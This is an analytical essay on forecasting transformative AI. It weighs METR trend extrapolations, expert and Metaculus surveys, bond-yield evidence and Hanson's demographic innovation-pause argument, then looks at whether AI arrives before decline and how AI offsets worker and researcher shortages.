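If the pace of AI progress kept doubling, according to 80,000 Hours, two years of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. However many of these periods are added, the total stays below two years, as in the formula for a growth-theory singularity. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, now calls METR's findings a big update towards superintelligence within one or two years. The evidence so far covers about one doubling of the pace, which is enough to take that possibility seriously but weak grounds for expecting it.

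### From a trend to a date for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, combines these ingredients in a computer model. One of its milestones is an automated coder, meaning AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose the time horizon at which a system could do this. Since real projects are messier than METR's tasks, the horizon has to be very long.
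2. Use past models to estimate how the horizon grows with computing power and better software.
3. Forecast how fast companies will add chips and researchers.
4. Let AI systems speed up the research as they improve, so that progress accelerates before full automation.
5. Run the model many times with different values for everything uncertain. The median is the date by which half of the runs have reached an automated coder.

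The first step is a judgement that no benchmark can settle. How much it matters depends on whether doublings get shorter. The table shows this with a simplified calculation that starts at 16 hours with a four-month doubling time. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
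| One working month | 14 months | 12 months |
| One working year | 28 months | 21 months |
| Ten working years | 41 months | 26 months |

If the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, raising the required horizon from one year to ten delays the forecast date by more than a year. If each doubling is faster than the last, the delay is only five months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. People who expect acceleration therefore have less reason to argue about how capable an automated coder must be.

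We cannot yet tell from the data which column is right. METR found that an exponential curve, in which the doubling time is constant, fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a definite date. That test ended before the speed-up at Anthropic began. The research group Epoch AI has compared seven curves, including a straight line, an exponential, and separate lines for models that reason step by step and those that don't. The separate lines matter for forecasts because a new kind of model can raise the rate of progress once without making it rise continually.

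*AI 2027* places the research speed-up that METR reported in early 2027, so on that measure events are a few months ahead of the scenario. An automated coder would still not be transformative AI by itself, because it would have to help produce systems that can do other work, and people would have to put those systems to use.

### Chips, power, money and pauses

METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. Beyond the 12 months, the most obvious possible constraint is slower growth in computing power.

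If computing power stopped growing and software normally supplies half of the progress, the doubling time would rise from four months to eight. AI would then reach month-long tasks 27 months after spring 2026 instead of 14. The delay would probably be longer, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments than they had expected.

The limited supply of electricity makes such a slowdown likely at some point. A company that used one gigawatt for computing, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and quadrupled that every year would need 64 gigawatts after three years. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average. More efficient chips reduce the amount needed, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

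Money has been easier to find, and rising revenue pays for more chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Two years at that rate would take revenue from $100 billion to $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of American GDP. So within a couple of years, either revenue growth will slow sharply or AI will already have changed the economy a great deal.

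Companies could also choose to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to do so in September 2026, during METR's assessment, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. At a four-month doubling time, a two-week pause in all research would lose an eighth of a doubling, too little to show up in any of these forecasts. A two-year pause would lose six doublings if every leading company observed it and their researchers did not spend the time improving software for the next training run.

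## What dates do expert surveys, forecasting platforms and markets give?

METR's trends mostly cover work that a computer can score. Using them to date AGI requires judging how much harder the rest of human work is, and surveys collect such judgements from hundreds or thousands of people. Recent median dates for AGI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2098. Much of that gap comes from how the questions were worded and who was asked.

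### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the strictest recent definition. The institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have predicted political events unusually well in past tournaments. This round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

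AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

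It is easy to misread this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The 50% applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century, so the chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

In the same way, the overall chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047, which implies a chance of about 40% by 2047. These figures are approximate because they multiply the median answers to two questions, and no one person may have given both answers.

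The panel is also predicting its own opinion. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal criticised an earlier question about what share of panelists would pick each of several scenarios as the best description of the world in 2030. If everyone were sure that the world would be exactly between two scenarios, they would predict an even split, and a reader who took that split for a probability would think they were completely uncertain. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for a probability. But if experts argue for years about whether a machine qualifies as AGI, the date will be later than the machine's arrival.

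Another question from the same round comes closer to transformative AI. Panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. If the Industrial Revolution belongs at level 9, levels 9 and 10 together imply a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040, well above the 20% or so for AGI. The gap may arise because some experts expect AI to transform the economy before it can beat the best accountants and lawyers at everything. The comparison is rough, though, because a few very confident people can raise an average without affecting a median.

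### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

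The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave even odds that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098 as the even-odds date.

The forecasts put full automation of occupations later than full automation of tasks, but it should come no later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The definitions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) do little to explain the discrepancy, since both concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them.

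*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in 2023, also found a large gap between the two dates, 2047 and 2116. One possible reason is that AI Impacts asks about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before asking about all of them. Respondents who have just pictured a surgeon at work may think of obstacles that they wouldn't think of when asked about "tasks". According to Portfolio, the survey team isn't sure why the gap is so large.

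The wording of the question also affects the dates. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. The second wording tends to produce later dates.

News reports usually give only the earlier date, 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions from the 2023 round into a single estimate, with a median of 2073. That summarises what the researchers said more fairly, but averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't show which one they would keep if told of the inconsistency.

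### Metaculus and the effect of definitions

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, gives much earlier dates. In late October 2026, about 1,800 forecasters had a median of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system. About 1,900 had a median of 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one, with a 25% chance that it arrives before 26 March 2028 and a 25% chance that it arrives after October 2036.

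The weakly general system has to pass a Turing test, a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game with limited practice. The general system has to meet harder criteria, including a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine, high scores on exam questions and programming problems, and the assembly of a complicated model car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses these harder criteria for a play-money market, where traders have put the expected date in 2036. An expected date is an average, so a small chance of a very late arrival pulls it beyond the median.

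A system could pass all these tests and still be a mediocre lawyer. It would then count as general on Metaculus but fall far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. That definition also requires AI to outperform top professionals in every desk occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation where this happens. Someone who expects it to happen in nine-tenths of these occupations by 2032 and in the rest by 2052 would answer 2052 under this definition, but 2032 if asked about nine-tenths of them.

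Combining forecasts that define AI differently can produce nonsense. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence to follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Adding that to their September 2027 date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their date for the first general AI system. The requirement that general AI be able to build a model car may explain part of the discrepancy, but only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, and medians do not strictly add up.

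The medians also move a good deal. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) went from July 2032 to October 2033 in two months, then moved three years earlier over the following year. Medians this unstable can distinguish the 2030s from the 2060s, but not 2030 from 2032.

| Event | Answers from | Respondents | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | October 2026 | 1,800 forecasters | September 2027 |
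| Metaculus: general AI | October 2026 | 1,900 forecasters | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts survey: every task | December 2024 | researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | April–May 2026 | expert panel | about 2057 (2050 if it comes before 2100) |
| AI Impacts survey: every occupation | December 2024 | researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | 2098 |

### Who answers

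With a looser definition, many researchers think that AGI is close or already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. The median answer is therefore three to five years, even though 52.4% of respondents thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. A small online poll may attract people with strong opinions, so this is weaker evidence than the larger surveys.

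People who build AI expect it to become highly capable sooner than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Anthropic's staff and American adults, found that 91% of staff but 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Staff may be better informed, because they see unreleased models and know what the company plans to build. But many own shares, and staff often joined because they already believed that AI would matter enormously, so they may also be biased.

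The AI Impacts survey, by contrast, probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who choose to research AI may be too optimistic about it. AI Impacts defends its methods in a *FAQ*, and in 2023 it found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This makes it less likely that the replies misrepresent the researchers it invited, but it doesn't correct for leaving others out of the sample.

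### What interest rates suggest

Bond investors have money at stake, which survey respondents do not. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect either an AI boom or an AI catastrophe. Someone who will be far richer in twenty years has little reason to save now, and someone who will be dead has even less. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract savings. A standard formula puts both effects together:

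r = δ + x + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, x is the hazard rate of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With δ at 1%, g at 1.5%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, r is 2.5%. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about the same in late 2025.

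Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within the next thirty years. These rates have risen since 2021, when they were below zero, but most of the rise came in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and while the Federal Reserve was raising short-term rates.

How much we can learn from this depends on how far yields would move. The table applies the formula to a thirty-year bond that pays only at the end. In the middle column, growth may jump from 1.5% to 10% a year after twenty years. In the last column, humanity may die out before the bond pays.

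| Chance investors give the event | Real yield, growth jumps to 10% | Real yield, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 4.8% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth would raise the yield by only 0.4 percentage points, and it often moves more than that in a year for ordinary reasons. Present yields are therefore compatible with the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but they are harder to reconcile with those on Metaculus. Forecasters there, though only 35 of them, expect world economic growth of 7.4% five years after AGI. If investors saw a 50% chance of such growth from 2035, the formula would give a yield of about 3.9%. So either most bond investors do not believe this forecast, or something stops their belief from raising yields.

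That could happen in several ways. Investors who expect AGI soon may control too little money to move a market worth tens of trillions of dollars. Those who expect extinction can't collect their winnings afterwards, so they do best to borrow and spend now, but banks limit how much they can borrow. Chow and his colleagues answer that an investor can profit much earlier, as soon as other people start to agree and bond prices fall. That would work if investors see a boom coming years ahead, but not if opinion changes only in the final months.

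A more serious objection is that the formula treats everyone as one average person. A programmer who expects AI to make the economy boom but eliminate her own job has reason to save more, and such saving pushes interest rates down. Ageing also pushes them down, because people save for longer retirements, so the demographic trends described earlier could be hiding an effect of AI.

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. By the formula, this would mean the releases made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. Yields could also have fallen because worried workers saved more. Because a fall in yields can have such different explanations, bond yields are better evidence of what investors don't confidently expect than of any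 particular date.

### How well have people predicted AI?

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made.

Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular explanation that people predict transformative AI just within their own lifetimes so that they will live to see it. When they compared predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies, the dates did not cluster just before death. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of amateurs, but AI Impacts later showed that this finding came from misreading a column in their spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their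 paper is still good evidence that people have long tended to predict AI about twenty years ahead, but it does not show that expertise is useless.

The AI Impacts survey partly fits the old pattern, since 2042 was about 18 years away when the researchers answered. But the date has moved earlier with each survey. It was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to about 18 in eight years. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that technology executives keep their breakthrough the same distance away as time passes, but the researchers have not done this.

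Recent forecasts of AI's benchmark results have mostly been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how well AI would do on three benchmarks by June 2025. The experts gave the results that AI achieved chances of 21%, 25% and 44%, and the superforecasters gave them lower chances. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* similarly found that benchmark results had outpaced most of its expert panel's near-term forecasts.

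Progress was again faster than the experts expected during the 2026 round. The panel's median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, but METR had already reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, while the superforecasters expected this in 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, METR's slowest estimate, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

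People can underestimate progress on tests and still overestimate how soon machines will take over a job, so one shouldn't bring every forecast forward by the same amount. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become very good at reading scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists and often struggle to find enough of them. A forecast about every occupation depends on many such cases, and benchmark results are of little use in predicting the slowest of them.

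The panels' estimates of the chance that AI research itself accelerates may also be out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether six years of AI progress could fit into two, a threefold speed-up. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%. METR estimates that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before. This doesn't settle the question, but it should raise both numbers.

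### A range to work with

Metaculus's definition of general AI is probably too easy to meet, and the panel's definition of AGI is very strict, so their forecasts can serve as rough early and late bounds on when AGI as most people understand it will arrive. Giving the two forecasts equal weight puts the chance of AGI at a bit over a quarter by the end of 2030 and about half by 2040. It leaves around a one-third chance that AGI arrives after 2050 or never.

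Readers who give weight to the panel's record of underestimating progress should choose an earlier median, perhaps in the early 2030s, while those who think Hinton's mistake about radiologists is typical could reasonably stay near 2050. The AI Futures Project forecasts earlier dates than either. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates only slightly earlier, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November update whose title gives 2027 as the expected date of an intelligence explosion. A date that early requires the recent acceleration to continue without a serious interruption, and the surveys and bond yields give little reason to assume that it will.

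Transformative AI could arrive somewhat earlier or later than AGI, so the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving could reasonably be anywhere from the early 2030s to about 2060.

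## Would transformative AI arrive before decline stopped it?

AI can only remedy a civilisation's decline if that civilisation can still build it. A reasonable median date for transformative AI could be as late as 2060, and the earliest projected peak in world population is 2056, so decline might begin first. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, the economist Robin Hanson says his default vision of the future is an economic decline and innovation pause that starts in about 40 years and lasts several centuries. He calls human-level AI before then an "off chance".

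### Hanson's innovation pause

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson starts from the fact that the world economy has long grown at a roughly steady rate. People make the easiest discoveries first, which should slow growth, but a richer world that knows more can pursue more ideas, which should speed it up. He infers that the two effects cancel, and that the number of innovations each year depends on the size of the economy. An economy that has shrunk to half its peak would then produce at most half as many innovations a year as it did at the peak. If it kept shrinking, innovation would dwindle to nothing, much as in Jones's Empty Planet.

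Innovation would also recover later than births, because the economy would first have to regain its old size. Hanson expects the new population growth to come from insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, who would lose little by rejecting new technology while so little was being developed. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, Scott Alexander calculates that if the Amish kept doubling every twenty years, as they do now, they would match the rest of the American population around 2250. By then the pause in innovation would have lasted almost two centuries, and the people able to end it might not want technology such as computers.

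To estimate how much innovation is left, Hanson compares two economies in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*. Both start at size 1. One doubles every D years forever, and the other halves every H years forever. The shrinking economy's total output over the whole future is finite:

∫₀^∞ 2^(−t/H) dt = H/ln 2

The growing economy's output over its first T years is

∫₀^T 2^(t/D) dt = (D/ln 2)(2^(T/D) − 1)

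Setting the two equal gives

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

If innovation is proportional to output, T is the number of years of normal growth that would produce as much innovation as the entire decline. Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the average doubling time of the world economy since 1980, and assumes that decline begins in 30 years. If H is 60 years, T is about 43, so the total innovation, including the 30 years before the decline, equals about 73 years of normal growth.

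| Population halves every | Fertility rate | Years' worth of innovation after the peak | Total, counting 30 years before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.05 | 28 | 58 |
| 60 years | 1.48 | 43 | 73 |
| 120 years | about 1.77 | 62 | 92 |

Hanson gives a fertility rate of 1.68 for the last row, which fits a replacement rate of 2.0, but his other two figures use 2.1. His choice of D matters little. If he had used the 20-year doubling time since 1961, the middle total would be 70.

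These figures measure years' worth of innovation, not calendar years. In the middle case, the first 30 years of decline bring 19 years' worth, the next 30 bring only 9, and all the years after that bring the remaining 15.

Hanson thinks building human-level AI by this deadline would be "quite a challenge". The formula alone doesn't support that judgement, because it estimates how much innovation is left but not how much is needed for human-level AI.

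### How far the assumptions can be trusted

A real economy would slow gradually rather than switch overnight from growing at 2.9% a year to shrinking at 1.2%. Hanson acknowledges that this would leave less innovation than his formula gives. If growth fell in a straight line from today, reached zero in 30 years and settled at the 1.2% rate of decline 12 years later, about 64 years' worth of innovation would remain instead of 73.

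He also uses population as a stand-in for the economy, although an economy shrinks only if its population falls faster than output per person rises. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, simulate 17 regions containing 99% of the world's people. In their simulations, the world economy grows by 1.8% a year between 2050 and 2100, even though population peaks in 2084. But they assume productivity growth, which rules out the outcome Hanson fears.

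A fairer test lets productivity depend on past output. Suppose productivity rises by half a percent whenever total past output rises by 1%, which roughly fits the growth of population and output since 1980. The innovation left after the peak is then 2D × log₂(1 + H/2D), or 56 years' worth, which brings the total to 86 years' worth. This correction raises Hanson's estimate of 73 and the one for a gradual slowdown lowers it, so 73 is a fair middle estimate if innovation follows the size of the economy.

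That premise is the weakest part of his argument. Alexander points out that the century from 1820 to 1920 produced railways, cars, radio and aeroplanes with 10 to 20% of today's population. He thinks research is becoming harder so quickly that a somewhat smaller population would make little difference. If innovation falls to 10% of its present level by 2100 anyway, losing 30% of the population would lower it to 7%. This is a good reason to doubt Hanson's emphasis on population, but it gives little reason for optimism, since a tenfold slowdown would leave much less innovation than Hanson expects.

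AI progress depends on the amount of AI research, which is a small part of the economy. Even if the rest of the economy shrinks, companies can keep expanding AI research by hiring people from other fields and spending a larger share of income on chips. This shift has a limit, but AI research is nowhere near it.

Hanson also leaves out machines that fall short of human level but still help with research. When population halves every 60 years, the number of researchers falls by about 1.2% a year. If software made each remaining researcher 1.2% more productive every year, total research effort would stay constant, which in Jones's models is enough to keep living standards rising. METR estimates that AI has already made progress at Anthropic markedly faster, which suggests that in at least one field machines are adding far more than 1.2% a year.

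Even if Hanson's formula is exactly right, it conflicts with few current forecasts. If population peaks in 2056, the formula allows 73 years' worth of innovation from 2026, which is as much as an economy with undisturbed growth would produce by 2099. The median answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply an almost 80% chance of transformative AI by then. Falling births could therefore prevent it mainly in the remaining 20% or so of cases, where it would have come after 2100 or never. If population peaks in 2084, as the UN projects, the deadline moves to about 2127.

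### When the decline is a sudden collapse

A collapse could come before any of these dates. A simple way to compare the two is to give each a constant hazard rate: a for the arrival of transformative AI, and d for a collapse deep enough to stop anyone making advanced chips. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(a+d)t). Multiplying this by a, the rate at which AI then arrives, and adding up over all future years gives the chance that AI comes first:

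∫₀^∞ a × e^(−(a+d)t) dt = a/(a + d)

The panel's answers imply about a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2050. If the annual hazard rate, a, is constant, solving 1 − e^(−24a) = 0.4 gives a rate of about 2.1%. That rate implies a 56% chance by 2065 and 79% by 2100, close to the panel's 60% and 80%, so a constant hazard fits its forecast quite well. For someone whose median is late 2032, a is about 11.6%.

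| Forecast for AI | d = 0.1% | d = 0.5% | d = 1% | d = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance by 2050 | 96% | 81% | 68% | 52% |
| 50% chance by late 2032 | 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

The figures are illustrative. The historical evidence supported a range of 0.01% to 1% for d, and the last column assumes the world is about twice as fragile as the top of that range. Even under that assumption, AI would probably come first on the earlier AI date, while on the later date the chance is close to even.

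Most people's forecasts for AI don't have a constant hazard. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This implies a hazard of around 20% a year at first and about 6% later. For any such forecast, the chance that AI comes before a collapse is the average of e^(−dT), where T is the number of years until AI arrives. If d is 1% and the 6% hazard continues after 2045, this chance is about 88% for Alexander's forecast, compared with 89% for a constant hazard with the same median. The shape of a forecast matters little here unless it leaves a large chance that AI takes a century or more.

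Averaging the inputs instead of the results can mislead, though. Someone who thinks the two forecasts in the table are equally likely, and sets d at 1%, should average the results, 68% and 92%, to get 80%. Averaging the two hazards for AI first would give 87%, because it would give the optimistic forecast too much weight.

The two hazards may also be connected. Rivalry between the United States and China makes both spend more on AI and makes a war between them more likely. The people most confident that AI is coming soon may therefore need to use a higher d than everyone else. A collapse might also delay AI by some centuries rather than prevent it, if the survivors' descendants rebuilt.

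### What decline would do to AI research

Decline could slow AI before stopping it, by reducing the supply of researchers, capital and chips. The supply of researchers is the easiest of these to predict, because nearly everyone who will be doing AI research in the early 2040s has already been born. The present fall in births therefore can't make much difference before then, but after that it could matter a lot in some countries. South Korea had about 640,000 births in 2000 and 230,000 in 2023, so without immigration it will have little more than a third as many 25-year-olds in 2048 as it had in 2025. The effect on AI would be smaller if talented people moved to where the research was being done.

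Capital may become more plentiful, since ageing raises saving while fewer workers need fewer machines and buildings. In simulations by Benzell and colleagues, the return on capital falls from 5.9% in 2017 to 1.6% in 2100, which would make data centres and chip factories much cheaper to finance. They also find that switching between the UN's 2017 and 2024 population projections hardly affects which regions adopt the most automated methods of production. The simulations cannot be used to test whether ageing slows the invention of AI, because Benzell and colleagues set the pace of invention themselves.

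Pensions could use up some of this money. In the same simulations, payroll taxes almost double worldwide, from 13% of covered earnings to 25%, if benefits keep pace with national income per head. That would leave young workers with less to save and governments with less to spend on research. Economists also disagree about the return on capital. Auclert and colleagues, whose method Benzell and colleagues criticise, expect it to be higher in 2100 than now.

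Chips are more vulnerable. A leading chip factory costs over $20 billion, which the company can recover only by selling an enormous number of chips. Hanson expects firms in a shrinking economy to avoid such fixed costs, even if that makes each unit more expensive to produce, and to keep repairing complicated old systems instead of replacing them. The most advanced factories are also concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea, which have some of the lowest birth rates in the world. A war or blockade there would do damage much sooner than a shortage of young engineers.

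*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a way to estimate the delay, by assuming that AI's time horizon grows in proportion to the growth in computing power. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, and that after a year a loss of chip supplies halves the growth in computing power, and so in the horizon. The delay would be less than two months for tasks that take people a working month, and about 16 months for tasks that take a working year. Shortages therefore cause longer delays the further AI still has to go when they begin.

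Ageing can also speed up automation. Acemoglu and colleagues found that countries with one fewer birth per 100 people had about 16% higher total factor productivity (how efficiently an economy uses its workers and capital) fifty years later. High-tech goods also made up a larger share of their exports. Earlier, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that ageing places adopt industrial robots sooner. The estimates for American industries are too imprecise to confirm the productivity result.

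China will be a severe test of this effect. Its working-age population is expected to fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100, according to the Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026). A shortage of young workers gives Chinese firms a strong reason to buy robots, but if China loses 70% of its workers, it may also lose many of the engineers who would improve those robots.

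### The price of a long pause

Hanson warns that slowing AI on purpose makes his deadline harder to meet. But a ten-year pause in AI progress starting now would still leave 63 of his 73 years' worth of innovation, so it would make AI miss the deadline only if AI needed between 63 and 73 more years of normal progress.

A fifty-year pause would be different because it would run 20 years into the decline. Only 29 years' worth of innovation would then be left, and because innovation slows as the economy shrinks, the next ten years' worth would take about 26 years.

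If the annual chance of collapse is a constant d, a pause of L years multiplies the chance that AI comes first by e^(−dL). On the panel's forecast, a ten-year pause would lower that chance from 96% to 95% if d is 0.1%, and from 68% to 62% if d is 1%. These figures assume the pause does not change d.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the economic cost of a pause will rise over time, because once AI can substitute for human labour and drives most innovation, stopping it would shut off the source of nearly all growth. That holds for a pause that switches off existing systems, but a pause can also keep them running and forbid better ones, as in "Plan A", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project that Rodriguez and Cox summarise. Plan A halts progress in the mid-2030s, when AI systems already outperform top human experts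 and cost less, and lets the halt continue indefinitely if nobody has worked out how to control more capable ones. A shortage of people could hardly threaten such an economy, because the number of AI workers doubles once or twice a year. Decline therefore makes a pause expensive only if the pause begins before machines can replace the missing researchers.

### Which declines are too slow to matter

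If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, falling births and ageing are far too slow to stop it. Only a sudden collapse could stop it, and if the risk of collapse is 1% a year, the chance of one by late 2032 is about 6%. A political crisis of the kind Turchin describes could delay AI without ending the research.

If transformative AI arrives around 2060, the shrinking generations will have begun to reach the age at which people do research, but population will be near its peak and their smaller size is likely to delay it by a few years at most. The risk of collapse matters much more by then. The chance of a collapse before 2060 is about 3% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and 29% if it is 1%.

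Slow demographic decline could prevent transformative AI only if AI needs roughly 70 to 100 more years of progress at today's pace, and if machines do little in the meantime to make up for the missing people. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2150 therefore has good reason to worry about birth rates now, but birth rates don't give someone who expects it in 2035 a reason to hurry.

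## Which causes of decline could AI remove?

Even if transformative AI arrives before decline can prevent it, it will remedy that decline only if it acts on the causes. The best evidence so far comes from programming and mathematics, because AI already does much of the work there and people have begun to measure the results.

### Too few workers

The simplest answer to a shortage of workers is machines that do their jobs. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested how well this works for programmers. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

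Developers who had adopted every generation of AI coding tool, up to agents that work on their own, saved changes to their code 180% more often. But they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

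New apps have multiplied in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bottleneck inside a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests (batches of changes submitted for checking) they completed. Records for 802 developers show that their output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company got close to its target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approving them without comment.

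Developers did not undo changes more often than before, so quality seems to have held up, at least in the short run. But they chose when to start using AI, which makes the size of its effect uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use, and He and colleagues think most companies would gain less.

Demographic decline is slow, so a gain of 30% rather than 180% would still offset a lot of it. If the number of workers falls by 1.2% a year, as in Hanson's middle case, 30% more output per worker makes up for about 22 years of decline. An ageing economy would therefore need such a gain roughly once a generation. But the gain would have to reach well beyond software, and people would have to want the extra output. Care for the elderly will be among the hardest jobs to fill, and automating it would require robots that can safely lift a frail person out of bed.

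### Too few researchers

In Jones's models, living standards depend on new ideas, so AI that did research would matter more than AI that filled job vacancies. Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can do research, because a proof requires no laboratory. In October 2025 OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only found existing solutions, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported.

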